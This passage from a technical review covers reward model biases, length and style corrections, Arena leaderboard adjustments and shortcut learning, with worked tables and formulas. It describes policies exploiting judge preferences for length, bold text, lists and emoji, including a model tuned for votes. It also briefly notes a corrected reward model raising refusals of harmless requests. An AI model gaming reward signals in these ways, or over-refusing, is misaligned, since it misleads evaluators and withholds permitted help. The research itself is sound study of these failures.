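Lamparth and colleagues found the same pattern in real reward models. They used a small Llama model to generate 64 answers to each of 512 prompts from AlpacaEval (a set of general instructions) and 807 problems from GSM8K. They then used each of the five reward models from Fein and colleagues' work to pick the highest-scoring answer in every set of 64, first with the original scores, then after calibration, and then after removing the length direction.

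On AlpacaEval, calibration cut the pooled correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037, averaging absolute values over the five models. But the average within-prompt correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116. The table breaks down the within-prompt figures and adds a length-adjusted win rate for answers chosen with the calibrated scores against those chosen with the original scores, where 50% means no change.

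| Reward model | Original correlation | Calibrated | Direction removed | Win rate, calibrated | Win rate, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI (Llama, 8B) | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork (Llama, 8B) | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork (Qwen, 8B) | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
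| Skywork (Qwen, 0.6B) | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The rise in the average from 0.103 to 0.116 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it comes entirely from the smallest Skywork model. Without that model, the average falls from 0.107 to 0.088. The direction of the length preference is more telling. Before calibration, three of the four newer reward models favoured longer answers to the same prompt, and after it all four favoured shorter ones.

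On the maths problems, calibration produced the opposite error. All five models favoured longer answers afterwards, and for the four newer ones the average size of the correlation between length and score grew from 0.02 to 0.12. A likely reason is that harder problems get longer answers and lower scores. The fitted curve of score against length then slopes downwards, so subtracting it adds a reward for length.

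The effects on quality were small and mixed. Calibration significantly lowered the AlpacaEval win rate for two reward models and raised it for two others, always by less than two points. On GSM8K, the accuracy of the chosen answers fell from 71.5% to 67.9% with the AllenAI model, a drop of about 29 of the 807 problems, and changed by less than a point with the others. Removing the length direction did better overall, raising the win rate for four of the five models and average GSM8K accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of the accuracy gain came from the DeBERTa model.

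A within-prompt correlation near zero didn't guarantee better answers. Removing the direction from the AllenAI model brought its correlation to −0.011 but produced the worst win rate in the table. The smallest Skywork model's win rate rose even though its correlation was the most distorted after calibration. The win rate is also an imperfect measure. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing only the requested length moved one model's length-adjusted win rate between 23% and 29%.

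Fein and Lamparth helped to write both papers, so they were testing their own method against a competitor's. They ran the calibration at its standard strength, which Huang and colleagues made adjustable, and a weaker correction might not have overshot on AlpacaEval. The comparison also doesn't show why direction removal did better. Its direction came from long and short answers to the same prompt, while the calibration curve came from answers pooled across prompts, so the advantage may come from the choice of data rather than from editing activations. Fitting the curve within prompts would settle this.

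Calibration did better in Huang and colleagues' own experiments. It raised accuracy on the original RewardBench by an average of 2.9 points across 33 reward models. When they used calibrated rewards to train policies by direct preference optimization, a method that learns from preference pairs without reinforcement learning, length-adjusted win rates rose by roughly 7 to 9.5 points.

The selection results show that a length correction left a dependence on length, often with the opposite sign. None of this demonstrates bias substitution, because Lamparth and colleagues did not measure confidence, formatting or any other feature of the chosen answers. Where quality fell, they cannot tell whether the cause was overcorrection or a shift to another feature.

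### Why a fixed test cannot certify a fix

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no improvement to the test set, such as more features, harder pairs or within-prompt statistics, is enough in general. Even if the test set lists the true quality of every response, no score computed from it can always distinguish clean success, success with drift, bias substitution and overcorrection.

The proof keeps the test set fixed and changes the reference policy. In the Gaussian model with $\beta = 1$, let the reward be $L + F + Q$, the sum of length, formatting and quality, and let the fix remove $L$. In the test responses, the three features are independent. In the reference policy's own answers, length has a correlation of $\rho$ with formatting and $\kappa$ with quality. As before, removing length changes average formatting by $-\rho$ and average quality by $-\kappa$. Four reference policies give four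 different outcomes:

| $\rho$ | $\kappa$ | Change in formatting | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Clean success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with drift |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The test responses, their scores before and after the fix, and their true quality are the same in every row, so any accuracy, correlation or win rate computed from them is also the same. Four developers could download the same corrected reward model, read the same benchmark results, and get these four outcomes because they started from different language models.

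The argument holds only if the test responses come from a source other than the reference policy. If they come from the reference policy and the developer knows $\beta$, weighting them by $\exp(r/\beta)$ approximates sampling from the trained policy. Comparing the results under the old and new rewards gives an estimate of the drift and the change in quality without any training. The estimate becomes unreliable under strong optimization, when the trained policy often produces responses that the reference policy almost never does, so the sample contains few or none.

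Despite the theorem, a benchmark score that cannot certify an outcome may still predict it fairly well. Wen and colleagues, whose results Lamparth and colleagues discuss, trained ten reward models with varying amounts of label noise and optimized a policy against each. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with policy performance under best-of-n, judged by other reward models, and 0.61 under PPO. RewardBench accuracy is therefore useful for choosing between good and bad reward models, but less useful for detecting a two-point loss from a length correction, particularly since reward models with similar accuracy led to noticeably different policies.

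A second theorem confirms that responses from both trained policies are enough to determine the outcome, given a list of spurious features and a measure of true quality. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by changes in those features and in true quality. The list and the measure are hard to obtain, since nobody has a complete list of spurious features, and true quality on open questions is what the reward model was supposed to estimate.

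Lamparth and colleagues advise developers to run best-of-n or a short training run with at least two reference policies from different model families, and to report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness. The judge of quality should not share the reward model's criteria, or it will reward the same mistakes. Even then, they say, a developer can claim only that no substitution occurred among the features measured.

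### Thirty methods and no certificate

Lamparth and colleagues then looked for this evidence in 30 published works on correcting reward biases and found that none reported enough to establish clean success.

Quality fell in at least one setting in five of the works. Two of these are data balancing by Singhal and colleagues and by Bu and colleagues. Two more are the methods in the best-of-64 test, where the drops appeared in the new experiment rather than in the original papers. The fifth is a length penalty for direct preference optimization by Park and colleagues, which lowered the win rate on a summarization task from about 56% to 45% at one setting of $\beta$. Park and colleagues called this difference statistically insignificant, while Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is significant.

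Another twelve works reported better answers from the trained policy but tracked too few other features to rule out drift. The remaining thirteen either did not measure the policy's quality or did not isolate the effect of the correction. No work in the survey measured confidence in the trained policy's answers, the feature that rose in the length-penalty experiment.

The thirty cases lack evidence of success, but that doesn't show that they failed, and some of the uncertified gains are large. Kim and colleagues, for example, retrained a reward model on extra pairs designed to separate length from content, and the policy's length-adjusted win rate rose from 19% to 37% while its answers got shorter. The policy may also have drifted undetected, but a developer would probably accept some drift for that gain.

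The standard is also very strict, since almost any feature correlated with length will move a little when length does. Lamparth and colleagues allow for sampling error, but they count a fix as having drifted if any feature moves beyond its margin, without correcting for the number of features tested. With 20 independent features and 95% margins, a fix that moved none of them would still fail this test about 64% of the time. They accept these false alarms to avoid missing real substitution. But measuring more features makes any fix less likely to pass, so the size of each shift is more informative than whether one occurred. In one of the few studies to measure an untargeted behaviour, Srivastava and colleagues found that their corrected reward model increased refusals of harmless requests under best-of-n by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points.

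## Formatting and tone after rankings were adjusted for length

Public rankings of chat models can fail in the same way as reward models. Developers have a reason to tune their models for a high rank, and both human voters and AI judges tend to favour longer answers. In 2024 the operators of two rankings began adjusting them for answer length. People then noticed that formatting and tone could also win votes, which looks like one exploit replacing another.

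### A win rate at equal length

AlpacaEval gives a model 805 instructions and has GPT-4 Turbo compare each answer with one from a baseline model. The win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the model's answer. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

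$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh(\Delta/s) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big).$$

Here $m$ is the model, $b$ the baseline, $\Delta$ the difference in length, $s$ the standard deviation of that difference, and $\gamma_x$ the difficulty of instruction $x$. The tanh gives diminishing returns to extra length. The adjusted win rate is the average prediction over all instructions with the length term set to zero.

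Suppose the model and instruction terms add up to −0.4, $\phi$ is 0.8, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The model's predicted chance of winning is 55%, but it would be 40% if the two answers were the same length.

The adjustment removed much of the benefit of verbosity. When Dubois and colleagues asked the baseline model for concise or detailed answers, its win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before the adjustment and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The largest falls in rank were among open models trained on preferences, as one would expect if they had been exploiting the judge's bias toward longer answers.

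The adjustment also created a new exploit. Dubois and colleagues took a set of GPT-4 answers and cut most of them to a few characters, keeping in full only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but a simple version of the regression attributed the losses to shortness and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. Regularizing the length coefficient reduced this to 12.2%. The fix clearly caused this exploit, though the exploit still works through length and not through another feature.

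Less artificial changes in length also affect the adjusted score. The shift between 23% and 29% mentioned earlier comes from *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), which used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to obey word limits. Only the requested length changed, yet at the best setting the model scored about as well as Mistral Medium, which normally ranks well above it.

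The regression removes the judge's average response to relative length, but a word limit also changes formatting and content. In one example, the model answers a question about handwriting in plain prose when limited to 20 or 40 words. It adds a bulleted list at 80 words, and with no limit it writes a numbered list with bold headings. The change in score could therefore come from formatting, content or leftover length bias, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

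### Formatting in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena's adjustment covered formatting as well as length from the start. Its operators fit a Bradley–Terry strength to each model from people's votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds a term to this regression for each of four style features: length in tokens and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For each feature, the regression takes the difference between the two answers' values, divides it by their sum, and normalizes the result. A 20-token gap therefore counts about 17 times as much between answers of 20 and 40 tokens as between answers of 500 and 520.

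The fitted weights depend on which features the regression includes:

| Feature | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.267 | – | 0.249 |
| Lists | – | 0.111 | 0.031 |
| Headers | – | 0.044 | 0.024 |
| Bold | – | 0.056 | 0.019 |

If a unit is one standard deviation, a one-unit lead in length raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 56%, and the same lead in lists raises it to about 51%. Leaving length out more than triples the weight on lists. Similarly, refitting the reward in the Gaussian model shifts the weight on length to formatting. A reward model trained on these votes without access to length would probably favour lists much more strongly than the voters do.

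Although the formatting weights are small, they changed the ranking noticeably. LMSYS compared overall ranks, with ties allowed, under each adjustment:

| Model | Unadjusted | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

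Adjusting for length alone moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 8th, and adjusting for formatting as well moved it to 11th. Formatting was therefore still helping its rank after the length adjustment. But the length adjustment only reanalyzed votes on existing answers, so it cannot have caused the formatting in those answers.

A fall in rank after the adjustment does not prove that a model was exploiting style. LMSYS points out that the analysis is observational and that some habits, such as working through a problem step by step, make an answer both longer and better. The adjustment may penalize models for these habits as well as for padding.

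### Tone, emoji and a model tuned for votes

In April 2025 the operators added tone and emoji to the adjustments. Chen, Chiang and colleagues write in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* that recent models seemed more emotionally expressive than earlier ones, and they wanted to know whether this helped. They counted emojis and used a Gemini model to sort each chatbot's tone into five classes, from very negative to very positive.

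With length and formatting also in the regression, a very positive tone had a weight of 0.029, a neutral one −0.026 and a negative one −0.043. Length still had the largest weight, at 0.238. In the raw votes, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. The regression weights look too small to explain that gap, so much of it probably reflects which models write cheerfully and how long their answers are. Very negative answers also beat negative ones 65% of the time, which Chen and colleagues attribute to users who ask the chatbot to insult them.

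Emojis had a weight of almost zero (−0.004). By the covariance rule, a model tuned for votes could still use them more if they accompany something voters reward, such as an upbeat tone.

One model tuned for human preference combined these features. Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, which ranked second, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Users noticed that the public version lacked the experimental version's expressive, emoji-filled style. The operators, by then called LMArena, said Meta should have made clearer that it had customized the model "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They also published more than 2,000 of the model's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes its answers in those contests as consistently longer and more formatted, with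 frequent emoticons.

Controlling for style and tone lowered the ranks of the experimental Maverick and Grok-3 and raised that of Claude 3.7. Maverick's answers were longer as well as more heavily formatted, so Meta's tuning had not replaced length with formatting or tone, and the answers appear to have combined all three.

### Judges that favour several features

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, looked for format biases in people, GPT-4 and reward models. In Arena votes, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. In AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 is the judge, the averages were 325 and 239. Both people and GPT-4 favoured bold text, lists, exclamation marks and affirmative openings such as "Sure", and GPT-4's preferences were usually stronger. GPT-4 also favoured emojis and links, but the human voters did not.

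Preferred answers may have more lists because they are better answers, so Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of formatting separately. They took answers containing a pattern, removed only that pattern, and asked each judge to compare the two versions, using 200 pairs per pattern. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the judge preferred the version with the pattern, with ties counted as half. An unbiased judge would score about 50. OffsetBias is a version of the reward model FsfairX trained further on data designed to reduce several biases, including length bias.

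| Pattern | GPT-4 Turbo | FsfairX | OffsetBias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 89.5 | 95.5 | 77.5 |
| List | 75.8 | 68.5 | 84.0 |
| Emoji | 86.8 | 15.0 | 28.0 |
| Exclamation | 80.5 | 28.5 | 38.0 |
| Link | 87.3 | 64.5 | 62.0 |
| Affirmative opening | 88.8 | 59.5 | 30.5 |

Formatting could reverse GPT-4's preference between two answers. In one case, both answers correctly calculated the length of a building's shadow, and GPT-4 preferred the more rigorous one until Zhang and colleagues added bold text to the other.

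Reward models can also favour style over correctness. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) contains a correct and an incorrect answer to each of about 1,300 prompts, each written in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting. It compares every correct version with every incorrect one. The top-ranked model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, had the accuracies cited earlier, 89.0% when style favoured the correct answer and 46.6% when it favoured the incorrect one. It scored 74.7% when the styles matched. When the incorrect answer was more elaborate, the model's accuracy was only 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code.

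These averages combine the effects of length and formatting, so they don't show how much bias would remain after a length correction. The bias also varies in direction. A SOLAR model in the same ranking scored 57.5% when the correct answer was more elaborate, 67.6% when the styles matched and 69.4% when the correct answer was plainer. *AdaJudge* (2026) still uses RM-Bench to test reward models for stylistic bias.

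### From a few biased examples to a formatted policy

A reward model can develop a format bias from very little data. Zhang and colleagues started with 71,600 preference pairs and removed every example containing the pattern under study. They then added a few pairs in which the preferred answer had the pattern and the rejected answer was the same text without it. Adding 0.14% of list pairs, at most about 100 examples, raised the reward model's preference for lists from 51% to 71.5%, and adding 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. Adding 0.7% of bold pairs raised the preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88%.

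Best-of-n selection exploited these preferences moderately. With a reward model biased towards both bold text and lists, increasing n raised the share of selected answers with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9% and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%.

Training had a larger effect. Zhang and colleagues took a model that rarely used bold text and trained it against the doubly biased reward model in three ways: offline DPO (direct preference optimization), iterative DPO, and PPO. In offline DPO, the model learns from one batch of its own answers, ranked by the reward model. Iterative DPO repeats this over three rounds with fresh answers.

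| Training | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | Length-controlled win rate | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |

Iterative DPO more than tripled the length-controlled win rate, while the share of answers with bold text rose from almost none to over a quarter. Scores on maths and coding tests changed by less than four points. Some of the rise in win rate may be real improvement that those tests don't measure, but the AlpacaEval judge is a GPT-4 model, and the length adjustment doesn't correct for its bias toward bold text. A developer couldn't tell from the adjusted win rate alone how much of the gain came from formatting.

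In a separate offline DPO experiment, both patterns also became more common even though Zhang and colleagues used a reward model trained without the injected examples. A policy can thus exploit formatting without a length penalty pushing it to do so.

### No measurement before and after a length control

None of these works measures how much formatting a model uses when trained with and without a length control. The closest comparison is between FsfairX and OffsetBias. The preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%, too large a change to be sampling error, and the reward model went from mildly favouring affirmative openings to disfavouring them more strongly. But it relied less on style overall. Its biases on the other four patterns shrank, and its RM-Bench accuracy when style favoured the wrong answer rose from 43.3% to 50.2%. Because the debiasing targeted several biases at once, the stronger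 preference for lists can't be attributed to the length correction, and no one trained a policy against both versions to see whether lists became more common.

Zhang and colleagues also report that a policy Dong and colleagues trained from the same starting model used bold text in 41.5% of its answers. Dong and colleagues penalized length in some of their training, but Zhang and colleagues do not state whether this policy was trained with the penalty, and they report no matching run without it.

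The timing also suggests that the bias towards lists existed before the length adjustment. Dubois and colleagues cite a 2023 paper for AI judges' preference for lists, and they introduced their length adjustment a year after that paper. A length control does not necessarily cause the exploits that people notice after it. The evidence from rankings shows that length, formatting and tone were exploitable at the same time, and that correcting for length left formatting and tone exploitable.

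In the Arena votes, the weight on lists rises sharply when length is left out, which suggests that longer answers tend to contain more lists. If the same holds among a policy's own answers to a given prompt, a small length penalty at fixed $\beta$ should reduce the number of lists. In the Gaussian model, such a penalty reduces formatting when length and formatting are positively correlated.

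## Which shortcut image classifiers use next

The evidence on formatting lacks measurements from before and after a length control, but image recognition studies have made such measurements for other cues. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data without being what the label is about, such as the lake behind a duck. Researchers can plant several shortcuts in a set of images, set how often each one matches the label, suppress one, and measure how the classifier's reliance on the others changes.

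A reward model is also a classifier, because the Bradley–Terry loss is the logistic regression loss applied to the difference in scores. This makes an image classifier retrained without one cue a reasonable analogy for a reward model refitted without length. The image experiments, most of which date from 2020 to 2023, are not evidence about current language models.

### One cue suppressed, the other left alone

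*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li et al., 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset for training networks to tell urban cars (sedans, hatchbacks) from country cars (trucks, vans). Each image shows a car pasted onto an urban or country background, with an urban or country object beside it, such as a stop sign or a cow. In the training images, the background and the object each independently matched the car 95% of the time. A network trained in the standard way was 97.6% accurate on images with the same mix. Its accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower when only the background was mismatched, 11.2 points lower when only the object was, and 69.2 points lower when both were.

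They then tried four methods that use labels for one of the two cues, mostly to reweight or resample the training images. The gaps in the table show how many points of accuracy are lost when only the untreated cue is mismatched. The accuracies are for images where both cues are mismatched.

| Training | Object gap, background treated | Accuracy, both mismatched | Background gap, object treated | Accuracy, both mismatched |
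|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.3 | 29.3% | 15.4 | 28.8% |
| Group DRO | 26.9 | 39.5% | 31.4 | 40.8% |
| DI | 27.0 | 69.5% | 36.1 | 58.4% |
| SUBG | 36.4 | 56.8% | 60.2 | 30.7% |
| DFR | 13.6 | 38.5% | 19.1 | 32.5% |

The gap on the untreated cue widened in all eight cases and more than doubled in six. Li and colleagues conclude that suppressing one shortcut amplifies reliance on the other. However, accuracy on images where both cues mislead also rose in all eight cases, so the treated networks depended less on the two shortcuts combined. When the methods had labels for both cues, both gaps shrank.

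The same paper reports a shortcut that nobody planted. In ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, many training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to every test image cut the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard network, from 76.1% to 49.4%.

The evidence that one fix strengthens another shortcut is much weaker on ImageNet. Retraining the final layer on images with altered textures reduced reliance on texture, but the loss of accuracy from the watermark grew only from 25.4 to 25.9 points. The watermark's boost to accuracy on cartons grew from 30 to 36 points, a difference of three photographs, since the test set has 50 per class. Li and colleagues also note that altering the texture can make the watermark stand out more, in which case the fix strengthened the other cue directly.

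Their remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate final layer for each kind of altered image on top of a shared network. Another classifier predicts which alteration a new image resembles and weights the layers accordingly. On UrbanCars this reduced the three gaps to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. But the method requires a list of the shortcuts in advance, and a developer who has just noticed the first one doesn't have that list.

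### A wider gap without a heavier weight

Alavi (2026) shows in *Peel, Don't Whack* that a wider gap does not necessarily mean that the network relies more on the untreated cue. In Alavi's simplest model, the shortcuts are independent once the label is known, and the classifier adds up a vote from each cue. A cue that agrees with the label a fraction $\rho$ of the time gets a vote of $\log(\rho/(1-\rho))$, which is 2.94 for a 95% cue and 2.20 for a 90% cue.

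Suppose the car's shape is a 90% cue and the background and object are 95% cues. On an image where only the object misleads, the total is $2.20 + 2.94 - 2.94 = 2.20$, and the classifier gets it right. If training makes the background uninformative, the total becomes $2.20 - 2.94$, or about −0.75, and the classifier gets it wrong. The object subtracts 2.94 both times, but the background no longer cancels it, which Alavi calls a loss of accidental support. When both the background and the object mislead, the same training improves the total from −3.69 to −0.75. Alavi proves that in this model, accuracy on the worst group of images never falls as training neutralizes more shortcuts.

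This differs from the Gaussian model, where refitting moved some of length's weight to formatting because the two were correlated. The gaps on UrbanCars don't show whether the classifier gave a shortcut more weight or lost the support of another cue.

Alavi's experiments mostly fit the theory. One used photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, with a watermark as the second shortcut. Neutralizing the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, but raised it from 66.5% to 93.4% on the worst group. In pictures of cats and dogs with four planted shortcuts, 97.6% of the statistically significant changes went in the predicted direction.

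The same thing could happen to a reward model. For example, a correct answer might be longer than a wrong one but have fewer lists. Before a length correction, the correct answer may score higher because of its length. With the correction, the wrong answer may score higher because of its lists, so a benchmark would show more errors due to formatting even though the reward for formatting had not changed.

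Alavi also found that a common test for shortcuts, counting how often changing a cue changes the network's decision, can miss them. With eight planted cues, changing one rarely changed the decision because the others outweighed it. Counting changed decisions detected no cues in three of five runs, while measuring changes in the network's score detected all eight. Someone auditing a reward model should likewise check how much the scores change, as well as which response scores higher.

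### Which cue comes first

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) ran the closest direct test of the strong claim in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*. In their training images of simple objects, colour, scale, shape and orientation each determined the label completely, so correlation with the label could not explain a preference for any one cue. They then tested the networks on images where the cues indicated different labels, to see which cue each network followed.

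Three quite different types of network followed colour almost every time. One also made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. On photographs of faces, the order of preference was ethnicity, then gender, then age. These preferences were largely stable across ten runs with different starting weights.

Scimeca and colleagues then let the favourite cue vary at random, so that it no longer helped the networks. Scale took over for the objects and gender for the faces, and the ranking of the remaining cues did not change. The next shortcut was therefore predictable both times from a ranking made before the fix. This gives some support to the idea that the order is predictable, but the evidence is only two datasets, with three cues left to rank for the objects and two for the faces. On the faces, the three named cues together did not fully explain how the networks reached perfect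 accuracy on ordinary images, so Scimeca and colleagues suspect another cue that nobody had labelled, which a ranking of the named cues would miss.

The order matched the simplicity of the cues. A network needed about 1,200 parameters to learn the labels from colour alone, 4,600 from scale, 17,600 from shape and more than 273,000 from orientation.

Networks can rely on a simple feature even when more complex ones predict better. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, define a feature's simplicity by how few straight pieces a decision boundary needs to use it. They gave networks one simple feature that allowed 95% accuracy and many complex ones that each allowed 100%. The networks used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data. Without the simple feature, the same networks learned the complex ones instead, and their accuracy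 rose to 100%.

Simplicity in this sense is hard to measure for a feature such as politeness. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found a more practical predictor, which is how well a linear readout can recover each cue from an untrained network. Colour was easiest to recover, then shape, then texture. When two of these cues predicted the label equally well, the trained network favoured the one that had been easier to recover.

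In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separately varied a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) and its availability (how easily the network can extract it). When the true feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, networks relied too heavily on the shortcut if its signal was 64 times as strong. Linear models were relatively free of this bias, but adding a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it, and more layers made it worse.

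The order in which a classifier uses shortcuts therefore depends on both their strength and their ease, and ranking them by correlation alone can give the wrong order for a deep network. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) proposes ways to measure both on realistic datasets, where nobody planted the features. Interactions between shortcuts are a further difficulty. *MiMu* (2025), which tries to suppress several shortcuts at once, lists the effects of these interactions as unknown.

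The order can also change during training. After one pass through UrbanCars, the network's predictions matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were near 71%. EIIL, a method that infers the shortcut from a briefly trained network, suppressed mainly the background after one pass and mainly the object after two, and each time it widened the gap on the other cue.

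### Preference pairs and ties

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of analysis to direct preference optimization, using a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in a set of features. Training this policy amounts to logistic regression on the feature differences between chosen and rejected responses, as it would for a linear reward model.

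They identify two routes by which a spurious feature gains weight. In mean bias, the chosen responses have more of the feature on average. In correlation leakage, the feature varies together with one that really determines quality. Take one feature of each kind, scaled so that the squared differences average 1. As long as score differences stay small, the weight on the spurious feature is

$$\theta_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mu_s - \rho\,\mu_c}{1-\rho^2},$$

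where $\mu_s$ and $\mu_c$ are the average differences in the spurious and the real feature, and $\rho$ is the average product of the two differences. With $\mu_c = 0.4$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the weight is positive if $\mu_s = 0.3$ and negative if $\mu_s = 0$. It is zero if $\mu_s = 0.2$, when the spurious feature accompanies chosen responses exactly as often as its link with quality implies. The theorem of Moya and colleagues treats this cancellation as an exception. In practice it would require a model that measures quality accurately, which reward models do not. The number of comparisons doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more of the same data doesn't remove the weight.

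Their remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in spurious features, and to pick the winner of each at random. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), a follow-up, explains why this addresses both routes. A tie has no difference in quality for the spurious feature to correlate with, and the random labels favor neither response on average. If a quarter of the training pairs are ties and the spurious features have five times the variance in ties that they have in ordinary pairs, then under simplifying assumptions the spurious weights shrink to at most 37.5% of their former size.

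Moya and colleagues tested ties on a language model (Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, according to *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the work) that chose the better hotel in each pair. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while features such as building age and lobby size only correlated with quality in the training data. Accuracy on similar data was 92% with or without ties. Ties raised accuracy from 74% to 83% when the spurious correlations disappeared, and from 64% to 87% when they reversed.

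Ties only shrink the weight on features that differ within them. If a developer's ties differ only in length, using them heavily has the same effect as refitting without length, and correlated features can absorb its weight. Ties that vary length, formatting and tone separately should work better, but someone has to confirm that the two responses in each tie are equally good. Moya and colleagues built their ties by hand or with simple rules, and they call building them at scale an open problem. Alavi's bird experiment suggests that mistakes could do serious harm. When 5% of the edited images contained the wrong kind of bird, accuracy on the worst group fell from 93.4% to 63.4%.

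Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, refitted a 9-billion-parameter reward model on reweighted preference pairs to reduce its bias toward elaborate style. On RM-Bench, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% when style favoured the wrong answer and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% when it favoured the right one. The fall resembles Alavi's loss of accidental support, since style had been helping the reward model on these easier pairs. Refitting also made accuracy collapse on sensitive-looking requests that a model should answer. Wang and colleagues traced much of this collapse to a small class of training pairs, so it probably resulted from how they had weighted the data rather than from another style cue taking over.

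### From a refitted classifier to a trained policy

The findings on the order of cues apply most directly when a developer removes a cue and then refits the reward model. They have little bearing on a length penalty, which leaves the rest of the reward model unchanged. Lost support can occur in either case because it doesn't require any weight to change.

Lamparth and colleagues compare bias substitution to the shortcuts that Li and colleagues studied, but the comparison no longer holds once a policy trains against the reward. An image classifier doesn't affect which images it trains on. In UrbanCars, one training image in 400 had both cues mismatched, regardless of what the network learned. A policy produces its own responses, so training can make a rare feature common.

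A feature that is easily available to the reward model may still be hard for the policy to shift. Length is easily available and easy to shift, but a reward model might also strongly favour answers written as sonnets, which are easy to recognize. A policy that almost never wrote sonnets would have to diverge far from its starting point to exploit this. A developer could therefore correctly predict which cue a refitted reward model will favour next and still be wrong about what the policy will do.

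## Ensembles of reward models and the errors they share

The corrections described so far mostly target features that someone has already noticed. An ensemble doesn't require anyone to identify those features first. It scores each answer with several reward models and combines the scores, on the assumption that different models make different mistakes. If that assumption held, a developer could avoid fixing one exploit after another. But an error that all the models share remains in the combined score.

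### Mean, minimum and variance penalty

Let $r_1, \dots, r_k$ be the scores that $k$ reward models give to an answer, and $\bar r$ their mean. A developer can train on the mean itself, on the worst case, or on the mean minus a multiple of the variance:

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i, \qquad \min_i r_i, \qquad \bar r - \alpha\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2.$$

The minimum uses only the lowest score in the ensemble. The variance penalty lowers an answer's score when the members' scores differ, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

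Both of these require the members' scores to share a zero point. Bradley–Terry training doesn't fix one for each prompt, so one member could score every answer to a prompt ten points below the others, and its score would always be the minimum. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevent this by adding a small term to the training loss that keeps the average of the two scores in each preference pair near zero.

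Suppose reward models A, B and C score answers by length and by one quirk, such as triple spaces between words. Their weights on length are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. Their weights on the quirk are 1.5, 0 and 0, so only A has learned to reward it. The table shows how much an answer's score rises with one extra unit of length, and how much further it rises with one or two units of the quirk.

| Reward | One unit of length | One unit of the quirk | Two units of the quirk |
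|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.90 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| Mean | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Mean minus variance ($\alpha = 1$) | 0.99 | 0.10 | −0.80 |

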